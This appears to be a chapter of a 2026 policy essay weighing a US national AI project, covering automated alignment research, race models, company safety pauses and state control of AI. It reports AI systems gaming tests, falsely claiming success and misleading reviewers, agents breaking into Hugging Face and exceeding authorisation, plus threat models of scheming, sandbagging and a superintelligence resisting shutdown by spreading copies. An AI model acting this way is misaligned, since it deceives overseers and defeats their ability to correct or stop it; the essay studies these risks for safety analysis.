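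The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops the second half of this argument in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He thinks the right goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Such a system can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, which could do the same work, and it may be much easier. It would help people finish sooner if they could solve the whole problem alone, and they might still be able to build it if they couldn't.

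Carlsmith adds that an AI capable of taking over would probably also be capable of excellent alignment research. It would eventually need to solve alignment for itself, to make sure its successors shared its aims. So there is probably a period in which someone has a good enough automated researcher and hasn't yet lost control of it.

The argument is a good one, but it shows only that researchers need access to stronger systems, not that they need it quickly. A laboratory that studies one generation of models for two years will learn more than one that studies the same models for ten weeks. Speed helps alignment if researchers have run out of useful work to do with their current models. That may have been partly true of some problems ten years ago, when no model could deceive anyone, but it is much harder to believe in 2026, when the leading models misbehave in ways their developers can't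 yet prevent. Carlsmith himself thinks rushing through automated alignment research during an intelligence explosion would be extremely dangerous, even if the research went well.

### What has to hold at each step

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, describe the plan as a chain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Copies of Agent N work with people on aligning its successor, Agent N+1. Together they then estimate the chance that Agent N+1 is scheming, which means pursuing a hidden aim. If the chance is low enough, they add Agent N+1 to the research team, where it helps to assess Agent N+2.

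The chain can reach a safe superintelligence only if four things hold at every link:

- *The current researchers are trustworthy enough.* A scheming Agent 2 could sabotage its work on Agent 3. It could also hold back good ideas, which researchers call sandbagging.
- *Someone can tell good alignment work from plausible work.* This could be a person, or an AI that people already have reason to trust.
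- *The methods carry over.* Whatever keeps Agent 3 honest has to keep Agent 4 honest too, although Agent 4 is more capable and may have a different design.
- *There is enough time.* The researchers have to do the work, check it and fix what they find before the next generation arrives.

If nobody finds a way to align Agent 4, the project's managers know they have failed and can stop. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about a convincing mistake, in which honest researchers and honest AI agents conclude that Agent 4 is safe when it isn't. Agent 4 would then help assess Agent 5. If each of five assessments has a 95% chance of being right, and one mistake doesn't make another more likely, the chance that all five are right is 77%. In practice, a mistake about Agent 2 would make a mistake about Agent 3 more likely, so the early assessments matter most.

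### What automated researchers did in August 2026

The most direct evidence for the plan is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study run largely at Anthropic. It covered ten failures: sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), deception, hallucination, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting the way success is measured, for instance by deleting a program's tests), and concealing uncertainty.

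For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel as automated researchers for up to 48 hours. Each researcher read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A separate copy of Claude checked the code and rejected any method that used test data or trained on a stronger model's answers. The researcher then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. Another program scored the result on three to five public tests, and all five researchers could see the scores.

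The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a test the automated researchers had never seen. An AI auditor that invented its own scenarios found less misbehaviour in almost every comparison. The gains appeared even in models up to 4.7 times as large as those the methods were designed for.

The experimenters asked 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years, to compete on seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

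Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest wasn't fair to the humans. The human researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and improve them, while the automated team submitted the best of roughly 150 attempts. With that many noisy scores, the top one is partly luck. But this unfairness doesn't explain another result as easily. In 30 further runs, the automated researchers were given a human idea to start from, and they did no better than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

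Anthropic's alignment blog has a version with a bolder title, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The word "mitigate" is important in both titles, because in follow-up comparisons on sycophancy, the full team closed only 23% to 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. The models also became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points out of 100 in half of them. The experimenters checked for lost abilities, but their check could reliably detect only larger drops.

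The failures were also the kind best suited to automation, because researchers already knew about all ten and had public tests for them, so they could use a score to tell whether a method had worked. Most of the models had only two to seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training), far fewer than the leading systems have. Nobody tested whether the improvements would last through heavy training on other tasks, which a project in a race would do next.

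A smaller test came closer to the actual plan. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received some alignment training but not most of it. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

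That is an encouraging result for a weaker system aligning a stronger one. But the final score came from the same audit Sonnet was working towards, so it is probably inflated. The two models were also only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a small part of the progress models have made since early 2025. If five generations made a decade of progress in one year, as in Aschenbrenner's scenario, each would have to align a successor about two years of progress ahead of it.

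### Checking work that has no answer key

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. In some work they only check whether a number went up, as in the August experiment. In ordinary science they also interpret results, and can test their interpretations with more experiments. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they can only think and argue about it. People have a good record of judging the first two kinds but a poor one with the third, where disagreements can last for centuries.

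Alignment research includes all three kinds. Measuring how often a model lies is the first kind, and finding out why it lies is the second. Deciding whether all the evidence shows that a superintelligence would be safe is at least partly the third. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic because he thinks building a good automated researcher may take mostly experimental work. That researcher could then run many experiments on how to judge the conceptual work.

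Carlsmith suggests, for instance, keeping recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Physicists from other fields could then try to use the AI to reach the same results, which would show whether AI helps people judge work they don't understand. Experimenters could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether people find more of them with an AI's help. But he doesn't know how much such methods can achieve. He doubts that a huge team of untrained online workers could judge new work in string theory, however cleverly someone divided it among them.

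Reviewers who can't judge a piece of work can still consider who produced it and why. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes a detailed alibi partly because the suspect couldn't have invented one so consistent. A superintelligence could invent such an alibi. So the less people understand of an AI's work, the more they depend on knowing that the AI was trying to help, which is what the alignment research was supposed to establish.

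Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic about checking. Nobody can safely give a new system the power to do great harm to see what happens, so researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they can learn from these. If developers train AI agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people don't notice. Some will be mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might give a file a name like "scheming_test", which would reveal to the model being studied that it is in a test.

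AI models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite 2026 figures from developers showing that, on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Reviewers can catch this fairly easily because the program doesn't work, but no such sign would reveal a false claim that a training method would keep a superintelligence honest.

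They also show how reviewers could go wrong even when every result is correct. Suppose reviewers start by thinking there is a 10% chance that a new model is scheming, and the model then passes three tests. An honest model always passes, while a schemer has a 20% chance of passing each one. If the tests are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.09%. But if schemers pass because they recognise a test, and those that recognise one recognise all three, the second and third tests add no information and the chance is about 2.2%. Reviewers who treated the tests as independent would then underestimate that chance by a factor of about 24.

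Automated research could make this worse because every researcher is a copy of the same model. In the August experiment, 98% of the methods that the automated researchers proposed on sycophancy used the same basic approach, and on power seeking 95% did. This was sensible, since the approaches came from well-known papers and improved the scores. But copies that think alike can share a blind spot, so agreement among a million of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among a million people.

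A proponent could answer that human scientists share mistakes too. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and later experiments corrected them. The same process should work for alignment while failures do little harm, as in the August experiment, where a bad method only wasted half an hour on one chip. It stops working once AI reaches a generation whose first serious failure might be irreversible. The plan therefore needs good methods of checking before that generation, and nobody knows in advance which generation it will be.

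### How far developers can trust the researchers they have

Chen and colleagues found that the automated researchers in the August experiment cheated in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the AI submitted the same model again, hoping for a luckier score. One called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", which made trying again the rational choice. In ten cases the AI made training data that copied the format of a test, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some methods involved more than one kind of cheating.

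None of the cheating produced a winning method, which is reassuring. However, 2.4% is only the share that the experimenters caught. They searched for cheating afterwards, partly by reading the models' written reasoning, where several of the cheats had openly described their intentions. Chen and colleagues say the models weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined system might tamper with the scoring.

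Events outside the experiment were much more worrying. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which published an independent investigation in August, found that hundreds of agents had worked together on the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. OpenAI took about a week after the attack to realise that its own agents were probably responsible.

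In September OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The company also reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

These events count against the first condition of the plan. A developer with more money and experience than almost any other couldn't keep its agents within their instructions, even though those agents were well short of superintelligence. The problem with reasoning matters because Aschenbrenner hoped the first automated researchers would "think out loud" in English, so that people could catch them plotting. He even suggested that developers treat giving up readable and truthful reasoning as a red line. He expected to lose this safeguard by the end of an intelligence explosion, but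 it seems to be weakening before one has clearly begun.

The events don't show that the models were scheming. METR thought the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored, which is closer to reward hacking than to a plan for taking power. With GPT-6.1 Astra, safety tests revealed a problem before release and the company acted on it, as Aschenbrenner would want, and a proponent can fairly call this a success. But the plan requires people to trust such systems with the research that decides whether the next system is safe, and trusting a system that far requires much stronger evidence than deciding not to sell it.

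Carlsmith sees three ways to proceed if scheming is a risk. The first good automated researchers may not scheme, perhaps because they are fairly similar to models from 2025, which he thought were very unlikely to be scheming. Developers may also learn to detect and prevent scheming. If neither happens, they could give possible schemers only work that people can check thoroughly, while denying them any opportunity to escape or manipulate staff. He finds this last option frightening and would use it only until the research made it unnecessary. It would confine the AI mostly to experimental work, leaving people to do the conceptual research at human speed.

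Critics who expect alignment to fail don't think a government programme would change much. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the danger of losing control as "high" for both an American national project and private companies under light regulation. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for decades, and the ratings are their judgment rather than a measurement. But they also ask how the project would notice that its own strategy had become too dangerous, and every proponent should be able to answer that question.

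### How much time the reviews would take

Suppose that an intelligence explosion produces five generations of models in a year, and that the project spends eight weeks reviewing the safety of each. The reviews take 40 weeks, which leaves 12 weeks, or less than two and a half per generation, to train each model and fix the problems found in the last review. If one model fails its review and needs another, the 12 weeks shrink to four, and if two fail, the project runs past the end of the year.

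Eight weeks isn't much time, either. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked on something for days. If each test takes a week, reviewers have time for only eight rounds in which to try a fix and learn from the result. The automated researchers in the August experiment could try about 150 methods in two days because each took half an hour to train. More chips would let the reviewers test more agents at once, but each test would still take a week. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment may fall behind capability for this reason.

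The project could save time by training the next model while reviewing the current one. But then Agent 3 would be helping to build Agent 4 before anyone knew whether Agent 3 was safe. The project could also have AI do more of the reviewing. This is the proponents' best answer, since a million copies of the AI could read every line of code and every conversation. The project would still have to wait for the long tests to finish, and for people to understand the findings well enough to make a decision.

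The table shows what a six-month delay could make possible. It also includes a project that takes ten smaller steps, because methods are more likely to carry over if each generation is only slightly more capable than the last.

| Schedule | Total weeks | Weeks of review | Weeks for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five generations, 8-week reviews | 52 | 40 | 12 |
| The same, with a six-month delay | 78 | 40 | 38 |
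| Six-month delay spent on longer reviews | 78 | 66 | 12 |
| Ten smaller steps, 8-week reviews | 52 | 80 | −28 |
| Ten smaller steps, with a six-month delay | 78 | 80 | −2 |

A six-month delay would more than triple the time for everything else, from 12 weeks to 38. The project could then repeat four failed reviews and still have six weeks left, or extend each review from eight weeks to about 13. Smaller steps make each review easier to trust but require more reviews. The ten smaller steps don't fit into one year and would slightly overrun even with the delay.

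The managers could also use the whole delay on one generation, giving it a 34-week review. Delaying a late generation would give them better automated researchers and a more dangerous system to examine. Delaying an early one would give them more time while people could still follow most of the research. This seems better if the main worry is a convincing mistake, because every later assessment depends on the first few. In either case, the extra weeks help only if the reviewers have tests that could reveal a problem. If a scheming model can recognise all of their tests, 34 weeks of testing will be no more informative than eight.

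A six-month delay also uses up six months of the project's lead. Pooling the American companies' chips might put a project about a year ahead, so two such delays would use up the whole lead. A project that was only four months ahead would lose its lead during the first delay unless its rival slowed down too.

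## Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

Reviewing each new generation of AI takes months, and only a front-runner could spare that time. Supporters of a national project therefore have to assume that the front-runner would use it for review. Events in 2026 showed that AI companies will stop some of their work for weeks after a frightening incident. There is much less evidence that a government would stop for months because of an ambiguous warning, and President Trump has said he doesn't want to slow down.

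### Cashing in a lead

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to get safety right, for example by doing extra work on alignment during the intelligence explosion. He mentions a delay of six months, which would still leave a country with a two-year lead eighteen months ahead. If the lead were only two months, he expects the Americans would almost certainly race ahead without pausing for safety work.

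This is a good reason to want a large lead, but a project with enough time to delay might not choose to. Its officials would have to know how far ahead they were and believe that their lead would survive the delay. They would also need a strong enough reason to stop, and someone with the authority to give the order.

If proponents' other arguments are right, the leader would find it harder to know how large its lead is and to rely on it. Commissioner Kuiken urged his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and an official who believes that can never be sure she has a lead to use for safety. Aschenbrenner himself warns that China could steal the model weights and then run its own intelligence explosion with less caution.

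Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, so any time the project spends on safety shortens the lead it could use for military dominance. Suppose the project would finish a year ahead of China if it never paused for safety, and needs to be eight months ahead to turn superintelligence into a decisive advantage. It can then spend only four months on safety, less than the delay he has in mind.

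Leopold Aschenbrenner acknowledges how hard it would be to stop when the alignment measurements are ambiguous. In his 2024 chapter *Superalignment*, he wrote that the country was not on track to have "a sane chain of command" for such decisions, and that no laboratory had shown much willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this choice into a simple model. It has four rules:

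- Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The letter *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

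Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the gap between them Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still winning. If it chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, since that is the chance that its AI would work. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as

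*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader's safety is therefore the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up can win with a level just under 0.4. Winning is then worth about 0.4 to the runner-up and losing only 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5), so it overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.4, winning and losing are both worth 0.2 to the runner-up, and it stays behind. The leader therefore wins at 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

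| Gap between the teams | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If total safety takes twelve months longer than no safety, and enmity is 1, Aschenbrenner's two-month lead is a gap of one-sixth in the model, and the chance of disaster is about 83%. His two-year lead allows total safety with a year to spare. The model therefore supports his view that the size of the lead matters enormously.

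Armstrong and his co-authors give every team the same enmity, but this calculation uses only the runner-up's. For an American project, that is how much Chinese leaders fear an American victory. Halving their enmity would allow as much extra safety as doubling the American lead. Aschenbrenner plans to reassure China by promising to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and not to interfere in Chinese affairs, but he would make this offer only once it was clear that the United States would win. By then, the project might already have gone through the most dangerous part of the race against a rival that had heard mostly about American dominance.

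The model makes an important assumption in the leader's favor, that winning by a day is as good as winning by a year. The leader therefore has no other use for its lead than safety, whereas a government seeking a decisive advantage would want to keep some of the lead. The model also assumes that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking, which the managers of a real project would not. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success.

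### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when the teams know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a number μ. The higher μ is, the more skill decides the race and the less a team can gain by cutting corners.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The expected gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*), again up to a maximum of 1.

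The table applies their formulas to two teams.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, μ = 1 and enmity 1 | μ = 2 and enmity 1 | μ = 1 and enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 42% |

A race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A leader that can see a rival just behind it cuts its precautions, while a team that knows nothing has no close rival to react to. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk, but a weak team wins only when all its rivals are weak too. Race safety can therefore either improve or worsen when teams also know each other's capabilities.

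In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to total ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test scores with each new model, so they know much more about one another. A closed national project would hide its scores. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this secrecy could reduce the danger if enmity between teams is high, though they note that it also makes it harder for teams to trust each other.

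The result on the number of teams is more helpful to proponents. When everyone's capability is known, and both μ and enmity are 1, the chance of disaster is 83% with five teams and 67% with two. "Racing to the Precipice" recommends encouraging teams to merge. But a merger could also make the remaining teams more hostile. Five teams with an enmity of 0.5 also have a 67% chance of disaster, so going from five mildly hostile companies to two national projects that dread each other might not reduce the risk. A proponent could reply that pooling the companies' chips would widen the American lead, which matters as much as enmity does. The model doesn't capture the effect of pooling because it draws each team's capability at random.

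### What later models add

Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once, whereas real developers choose again with every model, and this changes the value of secrecy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They can go on racing forever only if the risk is low. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace, presumably because neither firm can tell whether the other is still holding back. So secrecy could reduce racing when nobody planned to slow down, but it could also undermine a slowdown that both sides wanted.

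The same paper cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that supports a merger more directly. They found that splitting an industry into more competitors shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) also finds that firms competing for profit under a shared risk of disaster have a strategic incentive to take excessive risks.

A leader's caution may also do little to prevent harm from a reckless runner-up. In Armstrong's model, the runner-up's precautions don't matter because only the winner builds anything. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led to less safe development in a simplified race. If China responded to an American lead by dropping its own precautions, the United States could spend six months on safety and still suffer from a Chinese accident.

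Other writers treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this game to set out the case for racing. Each country gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, even though each would get 3 if both held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject these payoffs because they think proponents of racing greatly underestimate its dangers.

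RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) also applies the game to the United States and China. Each country could rush for fear of giving the other a decisive edge, or conclude that the risks of rushing outweigh the benefits of being first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that both countries end up sabotaging each other in a single-round version of the game, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

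A game between two equal countries is a poor guide to what a country with a two-year lead would do. It is more relevant to a country that is two months ahead, or that can't tell how far ahead it is.

### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise for cases where it has no significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This fits Armstrong's formula, in which a small gap leaves little room for safety, and also Aschenbrenner's claim, since Anthropic might still pause if it were far ahead. But the original promise had no such exception, and Anthropic added one when keeping the promise looked likely to slow its development. The managers of a national project could also weaken their safety commitments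 if they found that their lead was smaller than they had hoped.

The companies did stop some work that summer. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *Path to Astra* (2026) says OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, which had incidents of its own, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

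OpenAI went further in September after more incidents, when it said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

These pauses count against the view that competition makes stopping impossible, because both companies had strong rivals. But the two-week pause was a thirteenth as long as Aschenbrenner's six months. The pauses also followed break-ins and other misbehaviour that nobody could dismiss as an ambiguous test result. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret.

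OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest thing to Aschenbrenner's hard case, since the company acted on its own safety tests before the public saw the model. That was costly for a business, but a company can withhold a product and continue the research behind it, and the research is what matters in a race to superintelligence.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an extra year or two. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside their labs, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step a company can take without its rivals. Sam Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed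 Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

Evaluators could give a company a reason to stop, but having them doesn't in itself slow it down. Even a chief executive who publicly argued for a slower pace did not commit his company to slowing down alone. If Anthropic took an extra year and OpenAI didn't, Anthropic would fall behind and the world would gain very little time.

A merger would remove this problem within the United States, because one management could slow down without three American competitors overtaking it. This is probably the best argument for a national project to come out of the year's events. A merger would also avoid a legal difficulty, since competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law. In a column for Townhall, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute calls the industry's request for an exemption from that law "dubious". He welcomes the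 White House accord partly because it avoids a complete stall while China advances. But he also wants the companies to stop racing to build AI that improves itself, and to commit at least 75% of their computing power to serving users. A national project that followed this advice would probably spend some of its lead, because fewer of its chips would go to building the next system.

### Who could stop a state project

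The president would have final authority to stop a national project. Trump is due to hold that office until January 2029, which covers most of the period in which Aschenbrenner expects the project to start and the intelligence explosion to begin.

In mid-September Trump dismissed the calls for restraint. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and claiming that the United States was leading China and would continue to. He also said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). On 26 September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026).

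Trump evidently believes that the United States has a lead, and he takes it as a reason to keep going. This counts against the claim that a leader would spend its lead on safety, because it shows that a leader can be confident of being ahead and still not want to give up any of that lead. He did sign the accord three days after the remark about brakes, so he isn't against every precaution. He might also change his mind after a serious accident or under pressure from voters. Thayer cites a September poll in which a majority, including a majority of Trump voters, favoured an immediate halt to superintelligence development.

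Earlier national projects give proponents one encouraging example. In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts during a test of the Apollo capsule. NASA flew no crew for more than twenty months while engineers redesigned the capsule, even though the agency was racing the Soviet Union and President Kennedy had set a deadline of the end of the decade. But the capsule had obviously failed, so the example doesn't show whether a project would stop because of a slightly odd test result.

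The Manhattan Project is a less encouraging example. By the end of 1944, American intelligence officers in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The project had a very large lead over the rival it had feared, but General Groves kept up the pace. The war with Japan gave him a reason to, and a modern project would probably also find other reasons to hurry once the first was gone.

A state project could sustain a long pause more easily than a company, because it wouldn't need sales to pay its staff and Congress could keep funding it while it produced nothing. But it would escape much of the pressure to slow down that companies faced in 2026. According to Thayer, more than 1,300 employees of the leading laboratories signed an open letter asking for a slowdown across the industry. Researchers with security clearances at a closed site couldn't publicly describe what had alarmed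 them. If an agent misbehaved on the project's own network, there might be no outside victim to make it public, and officials could classify the report.

Congress could reduce this danger by setting the terms of a pause before it funded the project. A statute could list the test results that would stop the next training run, set a minimum delay and require someone outside the project to approve the restart. The president could ask Congress to change the statute but would have to do so openly, whereas Anthropic could rewrite its own policy. Without such a rule, the first sign that the leader wouldn't spend its lead on safety would probably be that it failed a safety review and didn't delay the next training run.

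## Does government control keep the system controllable?

A government that runs an AI project can decide who leads it, what it builds and when the work stops. This authority does not guarantee control over the AI itself, though supporters of a national project tend to assume it does. A president can have complete authority over a laboratory and still be unable to stop an AI that its researchers have built. The state has real advantages over a private company in keeping an AI under control, but the main proposals leave out most of the rules needed to make those advantages effective.

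### Authority and the off switch

"Control" can mean authority over the organization that builds a system, or it can mean the technical ability to correct the system or switch it off. An official with that authority can order a shutdown, but the order works only if someone has noticed the need for it and the staff can carry it out.

The Soviet state had complete authority over the Chernobyl nuclear power station. On 26 April 1986 the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button. The control rods had graphite tips, which briefly strengthened the nuclear reaction as they entered the core, and the reactor exploded within seconds. Tests at a plant in Lithuania had revealed this flaw in 1983, but the designers hadn't fixed it. The operators apparently didn't know about it, so a stricter chain of command wouldn't have helped them.

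OpenAI had full authority over the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but was slow to notice they were its own.

A superintelligence might also resist being shut down. Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy that people could simply switch it off, because a system with almost any aim would have a reason to stay on. It could spread copies of itself over the internet, persuade its operators to leave it running, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. They also cite researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send its source code to foreign governments and offer to help them dominate the world. Even if an American president had the original destroyed, a copy could survive in a country such as North Korea.

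Nobody has seen a system do all this. But if Rendall and colleagues are right that people could stop such a system only before it reached superintelligence, someone would have to order it stopped early, when the evidence of danger might still be weak.

### Why the state might do better

Aschenbrenner's case for government control in *Situational Awareness* begins with the weakness of the companies. He writes that their special governance structures collapsed when first tested, presumably referring to OpenAI's board, which had to take Sam Altman back days after dismissing him. He adds that a laboratory employee could go rogue unnoticed. He argues that the armed forces could already kill nearly every civilian in the United States, and that the country relies on tested institutions to restrain them rather than letting companies own nuclear weapons to balance their power.

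A state project also doesn't depend on sales, so it can stop more easily than a company can. And an elected government has a better claim than a chief executive to decide what risks the whole country should take.

The state has experience with dangerous technology too. The US Navy has run nuclear reactors at sea since the 1950s and, by its own account, has never had a reactor accident. The head of its reactor programme serves for eight years, twice as long as a presidential term, and is responsible for the reactors from design to disposal. This is probably the best example for proponents of a national project, because the programme appears to have stayed safe despite the Navy's secrecy and its strong incentive to keep submarines at sea.

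Government authority can also make an AI easier to shut down. If the AI copied itself onto rented servers at five cloud companies, its developer would have to ask each company to shut down the servers, while the government could order all five to do so. Officials could also keep the system at an isolated site from the start, where cutting the power would stop every copy. Barnett and Scher oppose a national project, but they agree that centralizing development might make it easier to halt, since officials would have fewer developers to deal with.

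A single project would also end the race between American companies, though the benefit may be smaller than it sounds. In Forethought's note on merging the companies, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson point out that teams inside the project could still race each other. Regulation could also slow separate companies without a merger. Competition helps safety in some ways, because rivals have reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. A merger would leave fewer people with both the expertise and the motive to expose the project's mistakes.

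Hadshar and Davidson add that merging the companies could make it politically harder to slow down. A president who had merged them to beat China would have to explain why the project was now waiting.

### Fewer people to find a fault

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that a developer working in secret leaves the search for faults to a small group of insiders and shuts out most of the experts who could help.

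Suppose a system has a serious fault, and each expert who studies the system has a 1% chance of finding it, independently of the others. With 500 experts, the chance that at least one finds the fault is more than 99%. With 20 cleared insiders, it is 18%. The insiders would know the system better, but even if each had a 5% chance, their combined chance would be 64%. Real experts share training and assumptions, so the chances for both groups would be lower than these figures.

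Secret weapons programmes have a mixed record of finding their own mistakes. Before the first atomic test, Manhattan Project physicists considered whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it wouldn't. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini Atoll, wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in its fuel would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. They expected a yield equivalent to about six million tons of TNT, but it was 15 million, and fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Outsiders might also have missed the mistake, but they couldn't check the design because it was secret.

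A proponent can answer that publishing the details of a superintelligence would let China build one too. That is a good reason to keep training methods secret, but the project could still publish its safety tests and the failures it found. It could also give a few dozen outside researchers security clearances and pay them to look for faults. Kokotajlo's objection is much weaker against a project that does both.

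### Who in government would do the checking

The federal government already has an office that tests advanced AI. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has since been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación from November 2026. The four largest AI spenders together spend $10 million about every seven minutes.

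CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. The center has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

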